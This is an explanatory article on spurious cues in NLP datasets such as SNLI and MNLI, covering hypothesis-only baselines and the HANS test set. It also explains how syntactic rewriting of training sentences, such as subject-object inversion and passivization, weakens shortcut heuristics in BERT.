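# Syntactic rewriting of training sentences to reduce spurious cues in language models

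## Spurious cues in text classification and how they are tested

A text classifier assigns each text a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers build one by training a statistical model on many correctly labelled texts, adjusting it to predict those labels. The model can come to rely on anything in the text that helps it do so. If most reviews of horror films in the training data are negative, the word "zombie" becomes a useful sign of a negative review, even though many people like zombie films. Such a feature is called a spurious cue because it correlates with a label in the training data but does not determine the label in the task itself. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, similarly define a spurious correlation as a prediction rule that works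 for most examples but does not hold in general.

Researchers sometimes speak of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to perform simple intellectual tasks but relied on involuntary cues from its handler. Benjamin Heinzerling's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019) describes a case from argument comprehension, a task in which a model must choose which of two statements makes an argument valid. The language model BERT reached 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and six points above the previous best system. Niven and Kao, who obtained this result, were suspicious of it and gave the model only the two candidate statements. Accuracy was still 71%, even though the right choice can't be reasoned out without the argument. Single words such as "not", "is" and "do" predicted the right choice better than chance. When Niven and Kao built a version of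 the dataset in which these cues were uninformative, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google presented in *BERT* (2018), appears throughout the research on rewriting. Its training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model trains on about 3.3 billion words of unlabeled text from books and English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces at random and hides most of them, and the model predicts the originals from the text on both sides. The model also learns to predict whether one passage follows another in the source.

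The second stage is fine-tuning. Developers take the pretrained model, which has 110 million adjustable numbers (parameters) in its smaller version, and adjust all of them on labelled examples of one particular task. If the task concerns a pair of sentences, the program joins them into one sequence, with a separator between them and a classification marker in front. The model's last layer holds a vector *C* of 768 numbers for that marker, which serves as a summary of the pair. A new layer with a weight matrix *W*, one row per label, turns the summary into a probability for each label:

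p = softmax(*CW*ᵀ)

Training lowers the average of −log p(correct label) over the examples. This loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so a model that compares the meanings of two sentences has the same loss as one that relies on the word "not" if both assign it the same probability.

### Natural language inference, SNLI and MNLI

Most work on syntactic rewriting concerns natural language inference (NLI). The model reads a first sentence, the premise, and decides whether it entails, contradicts or leaves open a second, the hypothesis. The first large dataset for the task was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). It has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks,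 saw the caption of a photo (never the photo) and wrote three new captions for it. The instructions gave this example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field.":

| Label | What the worker had to write | Example in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A caption that is definitely true of the photo | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | A caption that might be true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
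| Contradiction | A caption that is definitely false | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

The Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) followed two years later. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) reports that it has 433,000 examples from ten genres of written and spoken English. Crowdworkers again wrote the hypotheses. The training set contains about 393,000 of the pairs, from only five of the genres. MNLI therefore has "matched" test examples from the training genres and "mismatched" ones from the other five (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017).

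Writing three sentences for each caption is tedious, and workers found shortcuts. They made the caption vaguer to get a true sentence, added an invented purpose to get one that might be true, and added a negation to get a false one. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates all three with one SNLI item, whose premise is: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis mentions "at least three people", the neutral one has the woman selling sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction says she is "not taking money". The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example drops the number of dogs, turns dogs into animals, and adds a stick to catch.

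### What the hypothesis gives away

If such habits are common enough, a classifier should be able to guess the label without the premise. Two groups tested this in parallel in 2018, each using what is now called a hypothesis-only baseline, a model that is given only the second sentence in both training and testing. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of adjacent words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used InferSent, a neural network that processes the words of the hypothesis in order. Both groups compared their results with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label, which is close to one third in a balanced three-way task.

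| Accuracy (%) | Majority label | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | about 35 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | about 35 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

(For MNLI, Poliak and colleagues used the development sets, which are held-out data with public labels.)

Gururangan and colleagues identified the words responsible by ranking them by pointwise mutual information, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))], which is high when a word and a label occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The top words for entailment included general ones such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Those for neutral included modifiers and superlatives ("tall", "sad", "first", "favorite") and the word "because". Those for contradiction included "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", as well as "sleeping",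 which contradicts nearly any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that go with a given label. They counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI, all in contradictions. The share was 0.88 for "sleeping" with contradiction and 0.93 for "tall" with neutral. But no single word explains the accuracy in the table. The five words most typical of contradiction in MNLI each occur in fewer than 8% of contradictions, so the classifier must be combining many weak cues.

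Hypothesis length is another cue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. One reason may be that workers produced entailments by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of SNLI entailments but in only 0.2% of the other pairs. A hypothesis-only model cannot detect this overlap because it does not see the premise.

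A dataset can have a high hypothesis-only score without being defective. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it beat the majority baseline on six. One of the six is about whether participants in an event have properties such as being sentient, and the model scored 86.6% on it against a baseline of 65.4%. A model can guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false from ordinary knowledge of what the words mean. On another dataset, the model had probably learned that ungrammatical hypotheses tend to be labelled "not entailed", which is an accident of how that dataset was created.

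The hypothesis-only baseline also does not show whether a model with access to both sentences relies on the cues. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an "easy" part, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a "hard" remainder. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The lower score is still twice the majority baseline, so the model was also using information from the premise.

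Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on three NLI datasets generated by language models. Classifiers trained on one of these datasets did much better on the other generated datasets than on SNLI, which might mean that different language models produce similar cues.

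### Some terms from grammar

Explaining cues that involve word order requires a few grammatical terms. In *The lawyer saw the actor*, the subject is *the lawyer*, who does the seeing, and the object is *the actor*. A passive sentence turns the object into the subject and moves the doer into a phrase with *by*, as in *The actor was seen by the lawyer*. An it-cleft splits the sentence in two to emphasize one part, as in *It was the lawyer who saw the actor*. All three sentences describe the same event, but *The actor saw the lawyer* describes a different one, even though it has exactly the same words as the first.

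A parse is a record of a sentence's structure. A constituency parse divides the sentence into nested phrases, its constituents:

(S (NP the lawyer) (VP saw (NP the actor)))

Here S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. *Saw the actor* is a constituent, but *the lawyer saw* is not. A dependency parse links words directly and names each link. *Lawyer* depends on *saw* as its subject, *actor* depends on *saw* as its object, and each *the* depends on the noun after it.

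### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether NLI models use sentence structure or rely on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. It introduces HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set with examples on which three suspected shortcuts, or heuristics, give the wrong answer. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a model predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Under the subsequence heuristic, it does so when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and under the constituent heuristic, when the hypothesis is a complete constituent of the premise. Each of the last two heuristics is a special case of the one before it.

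| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT, entailment correct | BERT, non-entailment correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 0.98 | 0.16 |

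HANS has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of thirty sentence templates. The heuristic gives the correct answer in half of the templates and the wrong one in the other half. The sentences remain plausible when the subject and object are swapped (doctors can pay actors and actors can pay doctors), so a model can't use plausibility to find the answer. There are only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in many of these pairs. When a model trained on MNLI answers "neutral" or "contradiction", the scorer counts it as non-entailment. Chance is therefore 0.5, and a model that always answers "entailment" also scores 0.5 overall, with 1.0 on the half where the heuristic is correct and 0 on the other.

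BERT came close to that pattern, despite an accuracy of 0.84 on MNLI. It never gave the right answer when the second sentence simply swapped the subject and object of the first, as in *The judge called the lawyer* followed by *The lawyer called the judge*. Overall, three other models did about as badly or worse, including one that received a constituency parse as part of its input. Difficulty alone does not explain the failure, because Mechanical Turk participants averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well on both labels (75% for entailment, 77% for non-entailment). Nearly all of BERT's errors were on non-entailment examples.

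These figures are for 2019 models, and stronger models soon did better. Tu and colleagues reported that RoBERTa-large, a larger variant of BERT pretrained on about ten times as much text, scored 77.1% on HANS overall.

### Why the usual test set misses the problem

The usual way to measure a classifier is to set aside part of the data before training and test on that part. The held-out examples then contain the same cues as the training examples, in the same proportions. Suppose a cue points to the right label in a share *q* of the examples. If a model's accuracy is *a* on those examples and *b* on the rest, the test set reports

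accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

When *q* is 0.99, a model that fails on every example where the cue misleads scores only one percentage point lower than a model that gets them all right. Pairs that break the overlap heuristic are rare in MNLI, so the term with *b* has little effect on overall accuracy there.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set, but their accuracy on the subject-object swaps in HANS ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. MNLI scores were therefore a poor guide to which models would handle the swaps well. They can also hide the effect of longer training. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth.

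New subject matter does not solve this if the examples are produced in the same way. BERT's accuracy on MNLI drops only from 84.6% on matched genres to 83.4% on mismatched ones, and the accuracy of the hypothesis-only classifiers drops equally little. The crowdworkers had the same kind of task in all genres, and presumably the same habits. A test for a cue needs examples in which the cue does not predict the correct label.

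### Changing the training data

Such examples can also be added to the training data. McCoy and colleagues thought the MNLI data was more to blame than BERT's capacities, since earlier work had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the examples that contain a cue can backfire. Removing all contradictions that contain the word "no", for example, leaves "no" mostly in the other two classes and makes it a cue for those. They suggested balancing the cues across the labels instead.

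Data augmentation can reduce spurious cues by adding altered or new examples to the original training set. It is common in both image recognition and language processing, and usually aims to make a model less sensitive to irrelevant variation. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built on the HANS templates to MNLI, an increase of about 8%, after which BERT's accuracy on HANS rounded to 1.00 in every category. Since the added examples had the same form as the test, BERT could have reached that score either by learning sentence structure or by memorizing the thirty templates.

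Syntactic rewriting instead builds new examples from ordinary training sentences. For example, in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) turned the MNLI sentence *This small collection contains 16 El Grecos* into *16 El Grecos contain this small collection*. They added the original as a premise and the rewritten sentence as a hypothesis that does not follow from it. The two sentences share almost all their words, so a model that infers entailment from shared words gets the new pair wrong.

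## How a rewritten sentence changes the link between a fragment and a label

Adding rewritten sentences to a training set changes how often a fragment occurs with each label. A fragment is any part or surface property of the input that can act as a cue, such as a word or full word overlap between two sentences. Suppose *n*₁ training examples contain fragment *f*, and *k*₁ of them have label *y*. Another *n*₀ examples lack *f*, and *k*₀ of those have label *y*. The two shares are

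*p*₁ = *k*₁ / *n*₁ and *p*₀ = *k*₀ / *n*₀

and the gap *p*₁ − *p*₀ measures the link between the fragment and the label. If the gap is zero, the presence of *f* on its own gives no information about whether the label is *y*.

A model whose only input was whether *f* is present would minimize its loss by assigning *y* a probability of *p*₁ when *f* is present and *p*₀ when it is absent. Real models also take the rest of the text as input, so the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀ measures how useful the cue is to a model but doesn't determine how much the model will rely on it.

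### Rewrites that keep or remove the fragment

In an invented training set of 1,000 examples, fragment *f* occurs in 200, of which 180 have label A. Of the other 800, 320 have label A. The share of examples with label A is therefore 0.90 when *f* is present and 0.40 when it is absent, a gap of 0.50. The effect of a rewrite depends on whether it keeps *f* and whether it changes the correct label. The table shows the result of adding 200 rewritten examples of each type, where "changed" means that the new label is not A.

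| Fragment | Label | Share of A with *f* | Share of A without *f* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing added) | | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| kept | changed | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| kept | preserved | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| removed | preserved | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| removed | changed | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

A label-changing rewrite that keeps *f* produces counterexamples, in which the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. With *m* of them, the first share falls to

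*p*₁′ = *k*₁ / (*n*₁ + *m*)

while *p*₀ stays the same. The gap closes when *m* = *k*₁/*p*₀ − *n*₁, which is 250 in the invented set. Beyond that number, *f* becomes a cue against label A.

If the rewrite keeps both *f* and the label, the first share becomes (*k*₁ + *rm*) / (*n*₁ + *m*), where *r* is the share of the rewritten examples that have label *y*. If the rewritten examples are a random sample of those with *f*, *r* is about equal to *p*₁ and the share stays about the same. But syntactic rules apply only to some sentences. Min and colleagues, for instance, could use only MNLI sentences with full noun phrases as subject and object and a main verb other than *be* or *have*. If the sentences that fit a rule have label *y* more often than the rest, the rewrites strengthen the cue. In the invented set, 100 rewrites that all have label A would raise the share from 0.90 to 0.93.

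A label-preserving rewrite that removes *f* leaves the first share alone, because no new example contains the fragment. It raises the second share instead. If the rewritten examples are a random sample of those with *f*, then

*p*₀′ = (*k*₀ + *p*₁*m*) / (*n*₀ + *m*)

and subtracting this from *p*₁ gives

*p*₁ − *p*₀′ = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *n*₀ / (*n*₀ + *m*)

In the invented set, an *f*-free copy of each of the 200 examples adds 180 examples with label A and 20 without label A. The share among examples without *f* becomes (320 + 180) / 1,000 = 0.50, so the gap narrows from 0.50 to 0.40. Halving the gap would take 800 copies, four different ones for each original, and no number of copies closes it completely. The method is even weaker when *f* is rare, since *n*₀ is then much larger than any realistic *m*. These shares may understate the method's value, though, because they don't reflect that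 the model is trained on the same content with the same label, both with and without *f*.

Counterfactual edits, which change a sentence just enough to make a different label correct, can strengthen a cue, for example by removing *f* and changing the label (last row of the table).

### Word overlap in MNLI

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They found 2,158 entailments and 261 pairs with another label, so 89% of these pairs are entailments. Because MNLI has roughly equal numbers of each label, the share among its other roughly 390,000 pairs is about 33%.

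Inverting the subject and object, as in the El Grecos example, can produce counterexamples to this cue. Min and colleagues tried sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 sentence pairs, each containing an MNLI hypothesis and its inverted form. The shares below are calculated from the published counts and appear in neither paper.

| Inverted pairs added | Entailment share, all pairs with full overlap | Entailment share, without subsequence pairs |
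|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 101 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 405 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 1,215 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

The last column leaves out pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 1,274 entailments and 72 other pairs of that kind, and none of them are inverted pairs. If a model treats the two kinds of overlap separately, 1,215 inverted pairs are almost enough to remove the cue where the word order differs. But the entailment share stays at 0.95 for both subsequences and complete constituents (1,004 against 58 for the latter), so inversion provides no direct evidence against those two heuristics.

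Lowering the share for all full-overlap pairs to 0.33 would take about 4,100 inverted pairs, or 1% of the training set. A model may not need the share to fall that far. Adding the 30,000 HANS-like pairs, half of them entailments, lowers it only to 0.53, yet BERT's accuracy on HANS was then nearly perfect. In Min and colleagues' experiments, too, the distance between the share and 0.33 doesn't closely predict accuracy. On HANS pairs with full overlap but no entailment, BERT's accuracy rose from 0.28 without inverted pairs to 0.71 with 405, but only to 0.73 with 1,215, although the second increase in pairs lowers the share more than the first.

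These figures assume that the inverted pairs have full overlap, which isn't always true. In the El Grecos pair, *contains* became *contain*, so a strict count would exclude it. The choice of premise matters more. Min and colleagues also tried pairing the inverted hypothesis with the original premise, *There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection*, which doesn't contain the verb. These pairs have only as much overlap as the crowdworker's original pair, so most of them don't change the first share, and they were also less effective.

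The procedure also gets some labels wrong, because it labels every inverted pair as non-entailment. If the buyer met the seller, for example, the seller very probably met the buyer. These wrong labels lower the entailment share as much as correct ones do.

Some counterexamples are also less informative than others. Of the 261 already in MNLI, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as *I don't care* followed by *I care*. McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could learn to predict contradiction in these cases and keep relying on overlap in all others. That rule doesn't cover the remaining 128 counterexamples, and adding 405 inverted pairs would more than quadruple their number.

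New examples also change the counts for every other fragment they contain. In one version of their experiment, McCoy and colleagues withheld some types of HANS-like example from the added data. When they withheld passive premises that entail the hypothesis, many passive premises that don't entail it remained, and BERT scored 0% on the withheld type. They suspect BERT had learned to treat any pair with a passive premise as non-entailment.

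### A statistical test for single words

A word that occurs only a few times can go with one label by chance. Researchers therefore need to know how far a share must be from the expected value before it counts as evidence of a cue. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test for proportions. If a word occurs *n* times and a share *p̂* of those occurrences have a given label, then

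*z* = (*p̂* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share expected if the word carries no information about the label. For SNLI, with its three balanced labels, *p* is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000 to avoid false positives. This puts the threshold at a *z* of about 5. A word with 100 occurrences must then have the same label in about 57% of them, but a word with 10,000 occurrences needs only about 36%.

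Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information to find cues. With balanced labels, it ranks words by *p̂* alone, while the *z*-test also takes the number of occurrences into account. The *z*-test finds many more words, including common ones with a slight preference for one label. "For" and "to" have the two highest scores for neutral, perhaps because crowdworkers liked to add an invented purpose. "There" has the highest score for entailment.

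To see whether such small preferences affect models, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural. The model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

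The same formula works for other fragments. For full overlap and the entailment label in MNLI, *z* is about 58 before augmentation and still about 33 after adding 1,215 inverted pairs. Label-preserving rewrites that keep the fragment can raise *z*. Doubling the number of examples with the fragment, while the same share of them has the label, multiplies *z* by √2, although rewritten copies are not independent evidence.

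Gardner and colleagues also model how the cues arise. Suppose there are two equally frequent labels, and a writer who thinks of an example with word *w* and the first label discards it with probability *r* and thinks of another. Among the examples with *w* that remain, the share with the second label is

1 / (2 − *r*)

The expected share is 0.5 when *r* is zero and 0.67 when the writer discards half of them. Collecting more data from the same writers leaves this share unchanged but reduces the random variation around it, so more words pass the test.

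Researchers still look for cues at the level of words. *CoBA* (2025), for example, presents an augmentation method that uses a majority vote among models to identify words that may contribute to spurious correlations. A language model then writes new text from altered semantic triples (short statements of who does what to whom).

### How often an edit has to change the label

Gardner and colleagues next ask when small edits to existing examples produce data without the cue. They define the edit sensitivity *s* as the probability that an edit changes the correct label, and *e* as the probability that it adds or removes the word in question. Their result is that the association disappears from the edited examples when

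*s* = (1 + *e*) / 2

An edit usually changes only a few of the many possible words, so *e* is close to zero for most words, and about half of the edits should change the label.

The reason is easy to see when *e* is zero. If a share *p* of the examples with the word had label *y* before editing, the share afterwards is

*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

With *p* = 0.9, the share stays at 0.9 if no edit changes the label, drops to 0.1 if every edit does, and is 0.5 when *s* = 1/2. The dependence on *e* seems to be a mistake, because the last step of the published proof doesn't follow from the expressions before it, which give *s* = 1/2 for any *e* below 1. The published result agrees with this one when *e* is near zero, so the practical advice is the same.

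Gardner and colleagues checked the result on two contrast sets, which are test examples made by small, controlled changes to existing ones. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a paragraph, the ratio (1 + *e*)/*s* averaged 1.94, close to the ideal value of 2. Many words in the original questions were associated with "yes", but almost none in the edited questions had a detectable association. For the film reviews in IMDb, the ratio was close to 1, which means that nearly every edit changed the label. A word that stayed in place would then have become associated with the opposite label, and the edited reviews had associations about as strong as the originals.

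The condition applies to the edited examples on their own. Data augmentation keeps the originals as well, and this changes the answer. If a training set contains each original and one edited version, and *e* is zero, the combined share is

*p* − *s*(*p* − ½)

Consider a fragment that appears with one label with probability *p* = 0.9, where each original sentence gets one rewritten partner that keeps the fragment. If half of the edits change the label, that probability is still 0.7 in the combined dataset. It reaches 0.5 only if every edit changes the label. Always changing the label is therefore the right choice for paired data, but in a dataset made up only of rewrites, the fragment would then predict the opposite label.

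### Whether every correlation is spurious

The *z*-test treats any association between a word and a label as a fault in the data. Gardner and colleagues defend this by arguing that tests of language understanding should be competency problems, which are tasks where no single feature gives any information about the label. All correlations between single features and labels are then spurious. For example, a film review with the word "amazing" is more likely to be positive, but the word can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader wouldn't decide based on it alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful cue if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately.

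Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words isn't enough and that balancing everything is too much. Their toy training set has four reviews, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so single words are balanced. A model can still memorize the four word pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing word pairs in this dataset would require every pair to occur with both labels, which would leave nothing to learn. They also doubt that removing all correlations is desirable, since people rely on default assumptions when a text doesn't give the full context, such as that someone who receives a gift is probably happy.

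*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues that Gardner and colleagues' definition combines two kinds of correlation. Suppose that reviewers tend to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in *The pizza was amazing* leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The sentiment is therefore invariant to "pizza" but not to "amazing". Eisenstein takes the term from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which uses it for models that pass tests of how changing part of an input affects the prediction.

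Eisenstein constructs a small grammar to show that informativeness and invariance are separate properties. Each sentence has a food, a verb phrase and an adjective phrase, as in *The pizza / was not / too greasy*. The sentiment depends only on the last two parts. The grammar produces positive sentences about pizza and negative sentences about sushi with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and the other two combinations with probability (1 − α)/4 each. A pizza sentence is therefore positive with probability (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.8, 90% of pizza sentences are positive, even though changing the food never changes the sentiment.

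Adding a "not" can also reverse a sentence's sentiment when neither the verb nor the adjective alone gives any information about it. Suppose a positive sentence combines a plain verb with a positive adjective (*was delicious*) with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb with a negative adjective (*wasn't disappointing*). A negative sentence combines a plain verb with a negative adjective (*was disappointing*) with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb with a positive adjective (*wasn't delicious*). The verb phrase gives no information about the sentiment if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective gives none if β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only when the two probabilities are exactly one half. Every word in the verb and adjective phrases would then pass Gardner and colleagues' test.

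Real language is unlikely to be so evenly balanced. If people use the plain form 90% of the time for both sentiments, "delicious" appears in positive sentences in 90% of cases, even without any bias. A larger grammar has to meet more such conditions to be balanced. Eisenstein concludes that an association is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense, and that researchers need knowledge of the task to identify the harmful associations. The best candidates for removal are words like "pizza", which are informative although the label is invariant to them. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case with medical records. A hospital that sees many patients with a certain disease may also format its notes differently from other hospitals, and a classifier that learns the formatting will do worse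 on records from elsewhere.

A rewrite can easily replace "pizza" and keep the label, but removing "not" from a contradiction usually changes the label unless the new sentence expresses the negation another way. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, call features like "not" necessary but not sufficient, and they include word overlap among them. For example, *The doctor was paid by the actor* entails *The actor paid the doctor*, but replacing "doctor" in the hypothesis with a random noun usually removes the entailment.

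Joshi and colleagues tested whether training on balanced data keeps such features from affecting a model's accuracy. They trained RoBERTa-large on high-overlap MNLI pairs, with equal numbers of each label, and tested it on low-overlap pairs. It did poorly, especially on entailments. When they repeated the experiment with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, accuracy was similar with and without the marks. They attribute this difference to the skills that the two overlap groups require. High-overlap entailments often depend on the meaning of one or two words, while low-overlap entailments tend to require knowledge of the world.

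They also found that HANS tests more than the overlap cue. RoBERTa-large, trained on ordinary MNLI, was right on 56.2% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS, but on 93.6% of those in MNLI's development set that had more than 80% overlap. For the smaller BERT model, the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "probably", so part of the failure may come from unfamiliar grammar. Syntactic counterexamples could therefore help both by weakening the link between overlap and entailment and by giving the model practice with the constructions.

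## Swapping subject and object, and turning sentences passive

Min and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish between two possible explanations for BERT's failure on word order in HANS. The Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis is that BERT did not learn the necessary syntax during pretraining. The Missed Connection Hypothesis is that BERT learned the syntax but doesn't use it for NLI, because so few MNLI examples show that sentence structure matters for the task. Both hypotheses can be true, for different constructions.

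The two explanations lead to different predictions about data augmentation. If BERT only lacks the connection, a few examples of one construction should be enough to establish it, and accuracy should also rise on constructions absent from the new examples. If BERT lacks the knowledge itself, it has to learn how each construction affects inference, so it would need many more examples, and training on one construction would do little for the others.

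### How Min and colleagues made the new examples

MNLI comes with a constituency parse of every sentence. Min and colleagues searched these parses for sentences with one subject and one object, leaving out the telephone conversations because their data is noisier. They also skipped sentences with a personal pronoun such as "me" as subject or object, and those whose main verb was *be* or *have*.

Inversion swaps the subject and object. The verb keeps its tense but agrees with its new subject, so *the movie stars Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise* becomes *Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise star the movie*. Passivization alone keeps the meaning, so Min and colleagues inverted the sentence before making it passive when they wanted a different meaning. For example, *This small collection contains 16 El Grecos* becomes *16 El Grecos contain this small collection*, and then *This small collection is contained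 by 16 El Grecos*.

They paired the rewritten sentences with premises in two ways. The "original premise" method keeps the MNLI premise and rewrites only the hypothesis. The "transformed hypothesis" method discards the premise, uses the MNLI hypothesis in its place, and adds the rewritten sentence as the new hypothesis. The El Greco example comes from an MNLI pair in which the premise *There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection* entails the hypothesis *This small collection contains 16 El Grecos*. The table shows each new hypothesis and the label it receives under the two methods:

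| New hypothesis | Rewrite | Label, original premise | Label, transformed hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | Inversion | Not entailed | Not entailed |
| 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection. | Passivization | Entailed (same as in MNLI) | Entailed |
| This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos. | Inversion, then passivization | Not used | Not entailed |

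For inversion with the original premise, they used only MNLI pairs labelled as entailment, presumably because the correct label after inversion is unclear for the others. The transformed-hypothesis method ignores the original premise and label, so it has no such restriction and could use single sentences from any text. The random-shuffling control scrambled the words of both sentences in an MNLI pair (the hypothesis became *collection This Grecos El small 16 contains*) and assigned a random label. This tested whether a model could learn, without any syntactic rule, that sentences with scrambled word order support no reliable inferences.

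The restriction on inversion with the original premise limited that set to 1,215 examples, so Min and colleagues capped every method at that number. They also drew random subsets of 405 and 101 examples. The largest set adds only about 0.3% to the MNLI training data. A "combined" set mixed inversion and passivization in about equal parts. Of two further sets, one contained only the entailed passives and the other only the non-entailed ones.

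Min and colleagues added each of the 27 augmentation sets, one for each combination of method and size, to MNLI separately and fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on the result for three passes through the data. They trained 15 models for each size of the most successful method and five for every other combination, 165 in all. Within a combination, the models differed only in the starting weights of the classifier and the order of the examples. The baseline was the 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen had trained on MNLI alone. The augmentation sets are available on Hugging Face.

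### Results by type of rewrite

Accuracy on the MNLI development set stayed at 0.84 for nearly every combination. The next table shows accuracy on the HANS pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. Without augmentation, accuracy on these pairs was 0.28, below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

| Augmentation set | 101 examples | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|
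| Inversion, original premise | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Passivization, original premise | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Combined, original premise | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Combined, transformed hypothesis | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Entailed passives only | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Non-entailed passives only | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
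| Random shuffling | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Inversion with the transformed hypothesis did best at every size. Random shuffling gave no reliable improvement. In several rows, accuracy goes up and down as the set grows. This is probably noise, since accuracy on these pairs varies a lot between training runs and most averages come from only five runs.

On the HANS pairs that only swap subject and object, the best method raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.53 with 101 examples and to 1.00 with 405. These pairs have the same basic form as the training pairs, though with different vocabulary and simpler sentences. The improvement on other constructions is more informative. Accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.83 with 1,215 examples on one type of pair with a relative clause in the premise, such as *The actors called the banker who the tourists saw* and *The banker called the tourists*. On pairs with a prepositional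 phrase, such as *The judge behind the manager saw the doctors* and *The doctors saw the manager*, it rose from 0.41 to 0.89.

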